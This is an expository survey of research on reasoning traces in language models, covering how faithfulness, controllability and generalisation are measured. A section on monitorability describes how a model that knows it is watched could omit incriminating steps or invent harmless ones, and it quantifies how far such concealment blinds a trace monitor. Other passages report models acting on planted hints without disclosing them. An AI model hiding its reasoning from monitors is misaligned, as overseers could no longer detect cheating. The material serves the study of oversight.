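# Controllability, faithfulness and generalisation of reasoning in large language models

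## The three goals and the basic ways to measure them

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. Such models answer many questions better when they first write out intermediate steps. The text a model writes while working on a problem, before its answer, is called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. An ordinary model writes one when the prompt asks for it. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, writes a long one by default, usually because its developer trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

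Researchers want three things from these traces. They want to control how a model reasons (controllability), to learn from the trace what actually produced the answer (faithfulness), and to have ways of reasoning that work on familiar problems also work on unfamiliar ones (generalisation). In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) suggest that one kind of intervention might serve all three goals. Others doubt that the goals go together. The dispute is hard to follow without definitions, because people use each term in more than one way and measure each goal by more than one method.

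### Instructions about the trace and about the answer

An instruction can govern the answer, the trace, or both. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the trace as the text between the special markers around a model's reasoning, and the main response as everything after it. One of its prompts limits the reasoning to fewer than five words and asks for the sum of 10 and 5. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 15, but its trace opened with a remark about the word limit that already exceeded it. The same output would have passed if the limit had applied to the answer instead.

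Controllability is how far someone outside the model can set the way it reasons, whether by instruction, by training or by changing its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it runs. The usual evidence for it is compliance: the model reasons, or answers, in the way the instruction demands. The basic measure is a pass rate. Kwon and colleagues define a checker g that returns 1 if an output obeys its instruction and 0 if it does not, and average over n prompts:

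score = (1/n) × Σ g(instruction, output)

A few lines of code can check for capital letters or missing commas. Interpreting the score takes more care, because some outputs pass by luck. Kwon and colleagues set each model's word limit at the 20th percentile of the lengths of the traces it wrote with no instruction. A model that ignored the limit would still pass about one time in five, so a score of 20 per cent on that test suggests no control.

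### Deduction, induction and abduction

String matching cannot check whether a model has followed an instruction to reason deductively. Several later experiments depend on such instructions and use a standard division of inferences into three kinds.

In a deduction, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. For example, if all the flats in a building have gas heating and Maria's flat is in the building, then Maria's flat has gas heating. An induction rests on observed frequencies, and its conclusion is only likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Louise, a Flemish college student. 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, so she probably does too, though she may belong to the other 4 per cent. Abduction is inference to the best explanation. Someone who comes into the kitchen in the morning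 and finds a plate with breadcrumbs, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack. A burglar might have eaten there instead, but that explanation is more contrived.

The line between induction and abduction is blurry. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's criterion, an inference is abductive if it appeals to explanation, even when it also draws on frequencies. For example, someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others reasons abductively if they conclude that all elephants are grey on the grounds that this best explains the sightings. Tan and colleagues define induction for their models as inferring the most probable general rule that "explains all observations". By the encyclopedia's criterion, this looks a lot like abduction, so it is somewhat unclear which kind of reasoning "inductive" scores measure.

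Tan and colleagues get such scores by having a second language model, the judge, label the type of reasoning in the trace. The trace is compliant if the label matches the instruction, and it shows sensibility if the label matches the type that suits the task, regardless of the instruction. A judge can mislabel a trace when a model repeats the vocabulary of its instruction ("logically certain", "most probable") without carrying out the inference. Tan and colleagues report that their judges distinguished such repetition from actual inference.

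### What "faithful" means

The literature uses "faithful" in at least three senses. When Kwon and colleagues ask whether models "faithfully" follow instructions while reasoning, they mean compliance with the instructions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, include this sense and add faithfulness to a source text. In their example of the first failure, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish answers that it is Paris. In their example of the second, a summary puts the source of the Nile in the mountains of central Africa when the passage puts it in the Great Lakes region. A newer taxonomy, *HAD* (2025), keeps both under the same heading.

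The third sense is faithfulness to the computation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and most work on traces now cites this definition. The debate over reasoning traces is about this sense, because it is the only one that concerns how the model reached its answer.

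Soundness is different from faithfulness. A trace is sound if its steps are valid and support the answer (logicians also require true premises). Huang and colleagues also count unsound reasoning as unfaithful, such as when a model correctly reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8 and then divides by 2 to get x = 3. *C2-Faith* (2026) uses the word the same way. It replaces one step of a correct solution with a plausible but inconsistent one and tests whether judge models detect the change. But a sound trace may be unfaithful. For example, a model might choose option C because the prompt marked C as correct, and then write a valid argument for C. An unsound trace can also be faithful, for example if it shows the faulty division that actually led the model to x = 3.

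Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the program reached it. An explanation that is persuasive but unfaithful may be the worst case. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether it was right would not have needed it. They also want faithfulness measured by degree instead of as a yes or no, because any explanation short enough to read loses information and would fail a strict standard. Monitorability, a more practical notion, is how well an observer who reads the trace can tell what the model is doing and why.

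### Planting a cue

Researchers cannot directly compare a model's reasoning trace with its computation, so they look for signs of a mismatch. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions vary between tasks and models. Two families of tests date from 2023.

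In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) put worked examples before the question to bias the model towards a particular answer, then checked whether the trace mentioned the bias. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the outcome of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, saying that the final answers followed the bias while the traces gave some other explanation and left the examples out. Later versions of the test add a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B, or put the answer in a block of metadata.

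Zaman and Srivastava (2025) define the test formally in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* The model first answers the question without a hint. The researcher then picks one of the other options at random, adds a hint in its favour, and runs the model again. The test keeps only the items where the model switches to the hinted option, because there the hint presumably changed the answer. For each of these, the trace scores 1 if it conveys the content of the hint and 0 otherwise.

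Other researchers keep the items on which the answer did not switch. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) does this, and so needs three measures. Cue acknowledgement is the share of traces that mention the cue. Cue use is the share of answers that match the cued option. Hidden cue use is the share of those matching answers whose traces do not mention the cue. Matching is an imperfect sign of use, since a model can choose the cued option without being influenced by the cue, or be influenced by it and still answer otherwise. The first problem seems small in this paper's data, where the cued option made up 76 to 87 per cent of all wrong answers, far more than if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options.

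Mentioning the professor's remark in a trace does not prove that the model used it to reach its solution. The model can mention the remark and then solve the problem independently, or mention it at the end to check a finished solution. Nguyen and colleagues use acknowledgement as their working measure, but accept that it does not establish faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

A trace that doesn't mention the hint is also hard to interpret. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a trace may be incomplete rather than false, because a few sentences cannot report everything in a computation spread across a whole network. If so, drawing more traces should turn up more mentions. They drew 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for the small model Gemma-3-4B, but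 stayed below 0.5 for the other two models in their main experiment. With the metadata hint, extra draws hardly helped any of the three. This is decent evidence of incompleteness for one model with one kind of hint, but it is of limited use to a monitor, who will normally have only one trace to read.

Their transplant experiment is better evidence. They took traces that the model had written under a hint, placed them after the same question with the hint removed, and measured the change in the probability p of the hinted answer:

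indirect effect = average of [p(question, trace written under the hint) − p(question, original trace)]

With the professor's hint, this effect differed reliably from zero for all three models on every task, even though the traces did not mention the hint. A trace can therefore carry a hint's influence without mentioning it. Whether such a trace counts as faithful depends on what the reader needs it for. Its steps helped produce the answer, but a reader could not learn from them why they favoured that answer.

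Deciding whether a trace mentions the hint is also difficult. Zaman and Srivastava's judge model agreed with their own labels 80 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent of the mentions it flagged were real, and it caught only 31 per cent of the real ones. When mentions are rare, a judge can reach high agreement by nearly always answering no. The disagreements they report between tests remained when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words, but it is worth checking the judge's accuracy when reading cue-acknowledgement figures in general.

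### Editing the trace

Lanham and colleagues kept the question unchanged and edited the reasoning trace in four ways. They tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Edit | Procedure | Result that would count against the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the trace off after each sentence and ask for the answer | The answer stays the same, so the later steps may be mere justification |
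| Adding mistakes | Put an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there | The answer stays the same, so the model may be ignoring the trace |
| Paraphrasing | Have a model that cannot see the question reword the trace | Accuracy falls, so the wording may hide information |
| Filler | Replace the trace with rows of dots | Accuracy rises as it does with a real trace, so extra computing time may be doing the work |

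One of their questions illustrates the second edit. In an imaginary population, 30 per cent own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures and got 7.2 per cent, one of the options. When the edit changed 24 to 20, the model continued to 6 per cent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 per cent instead, so its answer depended on the text of the trace.

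The model's answers did not always depend on the trace. On algebra word problems, the answer with the full trace differed from the answer with no trace more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it differed less than 10 per cent of the time. Lanham and colleagues also plotted how often a shortened trace gives the same answer as the full one and used the area above that curve as a score, where zero means that the trace never mattered. Algebra scored 0.44 and the easiest science set 0.02. The score had little to do with whether traces improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet that set had the second-highest score, after algebra. The paraphrased traces did about as well as the originals, and the dots brought no gain, so neither hidden codes nor extra computing time explained the benefit of reasoning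 in that model.

Lanham and colleagues suspected that models rely on a trace when they cannot do the task without one. In line with this, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight sets, and on addition problems, dependence on the trace fell as the sums got easier. Their four edits are still in use. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of traces in languages with more and less training text, reports results for all of them.

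An unchanged answer does not prove, however, that the model made no use of its trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) illustrates this with a sum about apples. The original step adds 3 apples to 5 and gets 8; the corrupted step adds 7 and gets 12. The model may propagate the error and answer 12, bypass it and answer 8 without mentioning it, or correct it by noting that the problem gave 3, not 7, and answer 8. A test that looks only at final answers cannot distinguish the last two cases, although in the self-correction the model repaired the error in the trace. A model may also have relied on its original trace but had another way to reach the answer once the trace was corrupted.

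A changed answer is also limited evidence. It shows that the answer depends on the text, but Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* that the model may still use reasoning that isn't written down. A corrupted trace may also change the answer simply by disrupting the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) guards against this by designing each intervention to imply one particular new answer and counting only switches to that answer.

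Unsurprisingly, the two families disagree. The cue test checks whether the trace reports one known influence, and the dots test checks whether the answer needs the trace, so a trace can easily pass one and fail the other. Zaman and Srivastava ran the dots test on traces that had failed the cue test. In many settings more than 20 per cent of them passed, and in one setting 60 per cent did.

### Measuring generalisation

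A test of generalisation needs one setting where researchers train a model or build an intervention, and another where they try it out. The basic measure for a way of reasoning is the change in a model's accuracy, from before training to after, on tasks unlike the training tasks. It is a good measure of generalisation only if the two sets of tasks differ enough. For example, one method trains models to admit in their traces when they are exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Zaman and Srivastava note that it is unclear how widely the method generalises, because its held-out tests closely resemble its training data.

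The effect of an intervention can generalise as well. Model steering covers any deliberate change to a model's behaviour, by prompt, training or activations. Activation steering is the last of these alone: during generation, the researcher adds a steering vector, a fixed direction in the space of activations, to strengthen or weaken some behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues build vectors meant to make traces mention cues, and score them by the change in acknowledgement:

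change = (traces that begin to mention the cue − traces that stop mentioning it) / all traces

Efficacy generalisation is whether steering works at all in a given model and setting. Transfer generalisation is whether a steering vector built in one setting works in another. For example, a vector built on metadata hints can be tested on questions with a professor's hint, to see whether it does as well as a vector built on the professor's hint itself. Equal performance means little if steering doesn't work in that setting, because two vectors with no effect also match perfectly.

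### Ten questions

A hypothetical example shows how the scores relate to each other. A model gets ten multiple-choice logic puzzles. Each prompt includes an instruction to reason deductively and a hint in favour of a wrong option.

| Questions | Deductive trace? | Trace mentions the hint? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | yes | no | right |
| 3 | yes | yes | right |
| 4, 5, 6 | yes | no | the hinted wrong option |
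| 7 | yes | yes | the hinted wrong option |
| 8 | no | no | right |
| 9 | no | yes | right |
| 10 | no | no | a different wrong option |

Compliance is 7 out of 10. The traces for questions 4 to 7 end in wrong answers but count towards compliance because they are still deductions. Cue acknowledgement is 3 out of 10 (questions 3, 7 and 9). The model used the cue four times and did not acknowledge it in three of those cases, so hidden cue use is 3 out of 4. Accuracy is 5 out of 10.

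Now suppose that one thing changes at a time.

| Change from the first run | Compliance | Cue acknowledgement | Hidden cue use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7/10 | 3/10 | 3/4 | 5/10 |
| A firmer order makes traces 8 to 10 deductive | 10/10 | 3/10 | 3/4 | 5/10 |
| Every trace mentions the hint | 7/10 | 10/10 | 0/4 | 5/10 |
| Question 7 comes out right, with the hint still mentioned | 7/10 | 3/10 | 3/3 | 6/10 |

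The firmer order produces perfect compliance. Every trace now mentions the hint, so hidden cue use falls to zero, but the hint misleads the model as often as before. On the other six questions, the traces now mention a hint that may have played no part in the answer. In the last row, the hint misleads the model less often and the model gets more puzzles right, yet its rate of hidden cue use rises from 75 to 100 per cent because the one answer that dropped out of the count was the only one whose trace had acknowledged using the hint.

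The rate of hidden cue use also depends on how the model answers without any hint, which the tables leave out. If it gives the same wrong answer to question 4 without the hint, that answer is poor evidence that it used the hint, and the rate in the first run falls to 2 out of 3. These ten puzzles alone cannot measure generalisation. That would require the same four scores on a second set of tasks of a different kind, such as checking claims against news reports.

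## Arguments that the three goals support or oppose one another

Tan and colleagues suggest that activation steering might serve all three goals, but this is still a hypothesis because their experiments did not test faithfulness or transfer to new tasks. There are also two arguments against it: that following instructions uses some of the limited resources a model needs to solve the problem, and that an observer can learn more from a trace when the model has little control over it.

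### The argument from a common root

Tan and colleagues don't spell out why one intervention should serve all three goals. But they ask whether a model can separate a pattern of inference from the problems it learned the pattern on, and this question suggests the following argument:

1. Separation: a model can hold a pattern of inference separately from the problems it learned it on.
2. Recall: if it does, an instruction can call the pattern up.
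3. Work: when the trace displays the pattern, the pattern is what produces the answer.
4. Transfer: the model can apply the pattern to content it has never met.
5. Fusion: if pattern and content are fused instead, recall, work and transfer all fail together.

A model that represents the pattern "all A are B; x is an A; so x is B" separately from any subject matter could use it when told to deduce (controllability), derive its answer from it (faithfulness), and apply it to invented creatures (generalisation). If the model had only learned what usually follows in texts about flats and heating, it would have no general pattern to apply to the creatures.

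Some of the best evidence for separation comes from research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked which documents had made a model's answers more likely. Retraining the model without each document in turn would settle this, but the cost is prohibitive, so they used an estimate called an influence function:

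influence ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the training loss on the document, H is the curvature of the overall training loss, and f measures how well the model predicts a given answer text. The product estimates how f would change if the document had counted slightly more in training. Ruis and colleagues computed it for 5 million documents and two models, using 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

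A document that influenced the trace for one question about the slope of a line tended to have a similar influence on other slope questions with different numbers. Factual questions showed no such pattern. The answer to a factual question appeared in its 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of questions in the smaller model and 30 per cent in the larger one. The answer to a mathematical question almost never appeared in its top 500, but many of the influential documents showed how to do the calculation, in formulae or in code.

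This looks like a procedure that the models hold separately from the numbers. However, Ruis and colleagues limit the claim to questions within one mathematical task. A model could have one procedure for slopes and another for linear equations without a general capacity for deduction. The common-root argument depends on that general capacity, because an instruction to "reason deductively" does not specify a task.

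### Content effects

Research on content effects suggests that separation is incomplete. A content effect occurs when the subject matter of an argument sways a judgement that should depend only on its form. The argument "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is easy to accept because its conclusion is true, even though the argument is invalid. It is also easy to reject a valid argument, such as "all mammals can fly; whales are mammals; so whales can fly", because its conclusion is false. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that people and models both judged such syllogisms considerably more accurately when the content supported the logic. On a simpler inference task, both were accurate and the content made little difference.

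A later study, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), looked for the cause inside the models. It found one direction in a model's activations that controls its judgements of validity and another that controls its judgements of plausibility. The two directions overlap enough that adding the validity direction can flip a judgement of plausibility. Models in which they are more similar tend to show stronger content effects. The study also built steering vectors that separate the two directions, which reduced content effects and improved accuracy. Tan and colleagues hope for this kind of result, but it does not show whether the traces became more faithful.

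Training seems to affect the degree of separation too. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trains a model on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, to reduce what the paper calls "knowledge-reasoning entanglement". In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on traces from symbolic puzzles that require no knowledge of the world. Accuracy on realistic tasks in ordinary language rose by up to 14.6 points. This gain is hard to explain if patterns and content are wholly fused. If separation is a matter of degree, though, the three goals need not fail at the same point.

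The premise that the trace helps produce the answer needs its own evidence, because a model could hold a pattern separately, display it in the trace and get the answer some other way. Li and colleagues inserted flawed steps into the traces of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, as it judged whether requests for music playlists were safe. In easy cases, the model soon ignored the flawed step. In hard cases, the step shifted an internal signal related to safety for several more steps. Some difference was to be expected, because the researchers had defined hard cases as those where a flawed step damaged the model's performance. Still, like the edits by Lanham and colleagues, the result suggests that a single model's traces can help produce the answer in some cases and not in others, and the separation premise doesn't determine which.

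### Four invented cases

Cases that are merely possible can test whether one goal implies another, though they cannot show how often the goals come apart in practice.

Suppose a prompt tells a model to reason abductively about who took a parcel, and one of the premises states that Priya took it. The trace compares three suspects and concludes that Priya is the best explanation, but internally the model copied her name from the premise. The trace therefore complies with the instruction but is unfaithful. Tan and colleagues found a milder real example. Llama-3.3-70B, instructed to reason abductively about whether Missoula is in Montana, wrote that it was looking for the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", then relied on a premise that stated the answer directly. Their judge model detected this because the deduction was visible in the trace. It would miss the parcel case, where the trace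 shows only abductive reasoning.

In another example, a prompt tells a model to work out inductively, from records of past journeys, whether a bus runs on Sundays, but also includes a timetable that rules out Sunday services. The model writes that the timetable settles the matter, and it did reach its answer that way. The trace is faithful, but the model has not followed the instruction. The model may well be able to reason inductively but tend to reason in another way. Tan and colleagues found that models most often reasoned sensibly but contrary to instructions.

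In the third case, a model has learned to solve puzzles about train journeys by subtracting departure times from arrival times. It writes out each subtraction and relies on it, so if someone changes a figure in the trace, the answer changes to match. But the model fails on a puzzle about how long a stew was in the oven, which has exactly the same structure. Its traces for trains are faithful even though it can't apply the pattern to other content. It might also obey an instruction to subtract, as long as the question is about trains.

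Finally, a model can meet all three goals and still give a worse answer than its premises allow. Suppose a model knows that every key on the red ring opens the archive and that a certain key is on the red ring. The prompt tells it to reason inductively, so it notes that eight of the nine keys tried so far have opened the archive and answers that this one probably will, although the premises guarantee it. The model shows control by following the instruction. Its reasoning is also faithful if the count produced the answer, and it generalises if the model can count cases like this on any subject. Someone who wants correct answers needs sensibility as well, and full compliance can work against it.

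The train case is the most damaging to the common-root argument, because it refutes the claim that all three goals fail together when a pattern is fused with its content. The parcel case shows that an instruction can make a model display a pattern without using it to reach the answer. Two implications of the argument still hold. A pattern that is completely fused with its content will not transfer, which is close to true by definition. And if an instruction can reliably make a model carry out a pattern on unfamiliar content, the model must hold that pattern separately to some extent. Control and generalisation therefore have a common root, at least when control means control over how the model actually reasons. Faithfulness also requires that the model use the displayed pattern to reach its answer, which it can do whether or not the pattern is separate from its content.

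Some evidence also suggests that related abilities can vary independently in real models. *An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) specified tasks to four models by stating the rule (for example, y = 5x + 3), giving five examples of inputs and outputs, or giving examples and asking the model to write down a rule before using it. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on such functions was 30 per cent from examples and 96 per cent with the correct rule. Across models and tasks, the ability to propose a rule was generally unrelated to the ability to predict from examples, and models could sometimes predict well without being able to state the rule they were using. Following a stated rule resembles control, predicting new cases resembles generalisation, and stating one's rule resembles faithfulness. The analogy is loose and the models are old, so this is only modest evidence against a single underlying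 cause.

### Instructions compete with the problem

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, describe a "mutual interference" between reasoning and following instructions. On their account, training that improves reasoning makes models worse at following instructions, probably because a longer trace puts more text between the instruction and the answer, making the instruction harder to retain. Shortening the trace partly reverses this but lowers accuracy. When they added requirements about matters such as length, language and punctuation to mathematical problems, 21 of 23 reasoning models solved fewer problems.

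One possible explanation is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier pieces of text as it produces the next one. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) examines how reasoning draws a model's attention away from the constraints in its prompt. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that when a model failed a problem with constraints attached, it had usually given more attention to the constraints than when it succeeded. Together, these results are consistent with the problem and the instructions sharing a fixed amount of attention, but they don't establish this, since a model that is already going wrong may attend to its instructions more often.

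One objection is that constraints make the problem harder. Writing a proof without commas is harder than writing one with them, and a person would do worse at it too. To avoid this, Qi and colleagues took problems that a model had already solved, extracted five constraints from its solution, and added them to the prompt. For example, if the solution had two equations and 80 words, the new prompt might require the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 21 models, but solved only 91 per cent of the problems it had solved before.

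Part of that loss is unrelated to the constraints. Models answer somewhat differently each time, so a set of problems chosen because the model solved them once will include some lucky successes. For comparison, Qi and colleagues padded the prompt to the same length without adding constraints. In mathematics, six models kept 93 to 98 per cent of their successes with the padded prompt and 86 to 91 per cent with the constraints. The constraints themselves therefore seem to cause a loss of about 3 to 8 percentage points, which is smaller than the headline loss.

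A constraint may make a task harder even when the model already meets it. For example, aiming for 80 words is harder than happening to write 80. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out that even compatible requirements have to be met in the same text, so we cannot tell from a decline in performance how much is due to the model's limits and how much to the difficulty of meeting all the requirements at once.

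The conflict also looks weaker across models than within a single model. In Fu and colleagues' results, Qwen3-14B followed instructions best and was among the best at mathematics, while the model that followed instructions worst was also among the weakest at mathematics. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reinforcement learning may improve both task performance and robustness to constraints, so better training may reduce the conflict. The conflict is also mainly between control and accuracy. It could harm generalisation if instructions take up resources that unfamiliar problems need, but it has no direct implication for faithfulness.

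### Weak control makes a trace informative

The other opposing argument comes from AI safety, where researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading traces. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why this might work. First, some tasks require a model to write out its reasoning. Information moves through the model's layers in one direction only while it produces each piece of text, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which acts as working memory. Second, models tend to reason in the trace even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues add that training usually rewards reasoning models for the final answer alone, which puts less pressure on the trace to look good. The trace may therefore contain things that training would punish in an answer, such as an intention to cheat.

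Both reasons weaken if a model can shape its trace at will. Korbak and colleagues warn that future models may override the tendency to think out loud and, where they need the trace, deliberately obscure it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026), crediting earlier work, argues that monitoring succeeds partly because current models have poor control over their traces. Otherwise, a model that learns it is being watched could leave out the incriminating steps or invent harmless ones.

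A monitor learns less from a clean trace if the model can remove signs of cheating. Suppose that cheating shows in 60 per cent of a cheating model's traces, and that 1 per cent of an honest model's traces look like cheating. A clean trace then has a probability of 0.40 if the model is cheating and 0.99 if it is honest, so seeing one cuts the odds of cheating by a factor of about 2.5. If the model can tidy up its traces so that cheating shows in only 5 per cent of them, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.99, and seeing a clean trace barely changes the odds.

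The drop from 60 to 5 per cent requires a model that uses its control to conceal things. A model with the same control but no such tendency would be as easy to monitor as before. Weak control is appealing because a model can then be monitored without first establishing whether it has that tendency. Korbak and colleagues, however, think that training the reasoning process directly might make models safer, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for much better alignment.

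### Different kinds of control

One reply is that "control" covers several abilities, and the two sides of the dispute are concerned with different ones. Tan and colleagues want to control the kind of inference a model uses. Many benchmarks test control of format, such as capital letters or numbered sentences. Monitoring is harder if a model can leave information out of its reasoning trace or put false content in. A model might be able to switch from abduction to deduction on request but unable to keep a planted hint out of its trace. It would then be controllable in the sense that Tan and colleagues care about and still easy to monitor.

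Van Deventer and colleagues found evidence that some of these abilities differ. They gave twelve models eight kinds of instruction about the reasoning trace. Six asked the model to add something (such as a marker at the start of each sentence) or change the style (such as writing in Spanish), and two asked it to leave out a word or avoid the first person. Models that did well on one of the six tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.61. Scores on the two omission tasks were also correlated, at 0.74. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29, so models that were better at adding and restyling tended, if anything, to be worse at omission. With only twelve models and two omission tasks, the exact figures could easily change.

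They also found that many failures happen at the first word. Qwen3-32B begins its traces with "Okay" more than 99 per cent of the time, even when the instruction forbids it. Supplying one suitable opening token (a word or piece of a word) greatly improved compliance on many of the adding and restyling tasks, but helped little when the task was to leave out a word. A low score on a format task may therefore reflect a fixed habit of opening. Such a score is little reassurance that monitoring will work, because a model that opens with "Okay" can still conceal something later in the trace. In the same twelve models, the relation between control and monitorability varied with the kind of control and with the test.

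None of the eight tasks told the model which kind of inference to use, so this evidence supports only part of the reply. The rest depends on whether an instruction changes the model's computation as well as its text, which a compliance score does not measure. If a model told to reason deductively does so, and the trace shows the deduction, then control has not reduced faithfulness. If the model instead writes deductive prose while using some other process, as in the parcel case, it has shown that it can write a misleading trace, which is the concern behind the argument for weak control.

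### What each argument predicts

Some results fit more than one of these arguments. If accuracy falls when a model follows an instruction to use an unsuitable kind of reasoning, the instruction may have used up resources needed to solve the problem, or the reasoning may have been wrong for the problem. An experiment can separate these explanations by also telling the model to use a suitable kind of reasoning, since only the first explanation predicts that accuracy will fall in that case too.

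| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common root | An intervention that makes models use the ordered kind of inference also makes traces more faithful and works on new tasks. Models with weaker content effects do better on all three goals. | Compliance rises but hidden cue use does not fall, or the gain disappears on new tasks. |
| Competition | Accuracy falls as instructions accumulate, even when they suit the problem. Training for longer reasoning lowers compliance. | Training improves compliance and accuracy together, on hard problems as well as easy ones. |
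| Weak control | As models gain control over their traces, monitors catch less, especially when the model has a reason to hide something. | Models gain the ability to omit and invent content under pressure to conceal, and monitors catch as much as before. |
| Different kinds of control | Control over inference, format and omission can change separately. Monitoring suffers mainly from control over what the trace omits or invents. | One intervention raises all kinds of control together, or control over format alone makes traces harder to monitor. |

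## Experiments that order a model to reason in an unsuitable way

To test control over reasoning, Tan and colleagues gave models problems that suit one kind of inference and told them to use another. A model must then either disobey the instruction or reason in a way that doesn't suit the problem. The team released the study in April 2026 and revised it in May, adding results for models with a built-in thinking mode.

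They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Suitable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Decide whether a claim follows from a set of premises | Deduction |
| SPR | Predict the next number in a sequence built from recurring arithmetic operations | Induction |
| αNLI | Given the beginning and end of a story, choose the more plausible of two middles | Abduction |
| RECV | Check real claims from Wikipedia and Twitter against evidence | Deduction or abduction, as human annotators labelled each question |

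Each question came with one of three instructions, each of which told the model that it was a logician and described one kind of inference in a few sentences. The eight models in the main comparison were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, and a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama, Qwen3 and Olmo families. A judge model then labelled each trace as deductive, inductive, abductive or direct, meaning that it had no intermediate steps.

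### How often models obeyed

The judge's label can match the instruction, the task, both or neither. Tan and colleagues report how often each outcome occurred on average, but their averages include prompts where the instruction suited the task. If they used each instruction equally often, a third of the prompts contained no conflict. The last two columns below use that assumption to separate prompts with a conflict from those without one.

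| Outcome | All prompts | Prompts without a conflict | Prompts with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and compliant | 32.2% | 97% | impossible |
| Sensible but not compliant | 43.5% | impossible | 65% |
| Compliant but not sensible | 18.6% | impossible | 28% |
| Neither | 5.7% | 3% | 7% |

After the other three outcomes, the remaining 32.2 per cent of responses were both sensible and compliant. A response can be both only when the instruction does not conflict with suitable reasoning, which was the case for a third of the prompts, so models achieved this about 97 per cent of the time when it was possible (32.2 / 33.3). In the other two-thirds, where the two conflicted, models kept to the suitable reasoning about 65 per cent of the time (43.5 / 66.7) and obeyed the instruction about 28 per cent of the time (18.6 / 66.7).

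Overall compliance was about 51 per cent, but this overstates how controllable the models were, because a model that ignored every instruction and always reasoned suitably would still score 33 per cent. The smaller Olmo model had the lowest compliance, at 39 per cent. If it followed suitable instructions as often as the average model did, it obeyed only about one unsuitable instruction in ten. The smaller Llama model had the highest compliance, at 65.1 per cent, and on the same assumption it obeyed about half of the unsuitable instructions. It also had the lowest sensibility, at 58.2 per cent, partly because a response that obeys an unsuitable instruction doesn't count as sensible. GPT-5.1 had the highest sensibility, at 88.1 per cent.

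Larger models were generally more sensible, but Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B scored almost the same with their thinking mode off, at 73.5 and 73.9 per cent. Compliance rose with size in the Qwen3 and Olmo families but fell in the Llama family. Tan and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how each developer trained its models after pretraining.

### Whether unsuitable reasoning costs accuracy

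Tan and colleagues report that on FOLIO, the logic dataset, sensible traces were 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate than traces that followed an unsuitable instruction. Their figures for individual models vary more widely. The gap between responses that were sensible and compliant and those that were only compliant was 7 points for the smaller Olmo model and 46 for Gemini 3 Flash. They give no figure for unsuitable but compliant reasoning by GPT-5.1 on FOLIO, presumably because the model almost never produced any.

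On RECV, the claim-checking dataset, the differences in accuracy between categories were all under 20 points. Five of the eight models were slightly more accurate when they followed an unsuitable instruction than when they followed a suitable one. The smaller Llama model's accuracy was about 83 per cent in all three categories.

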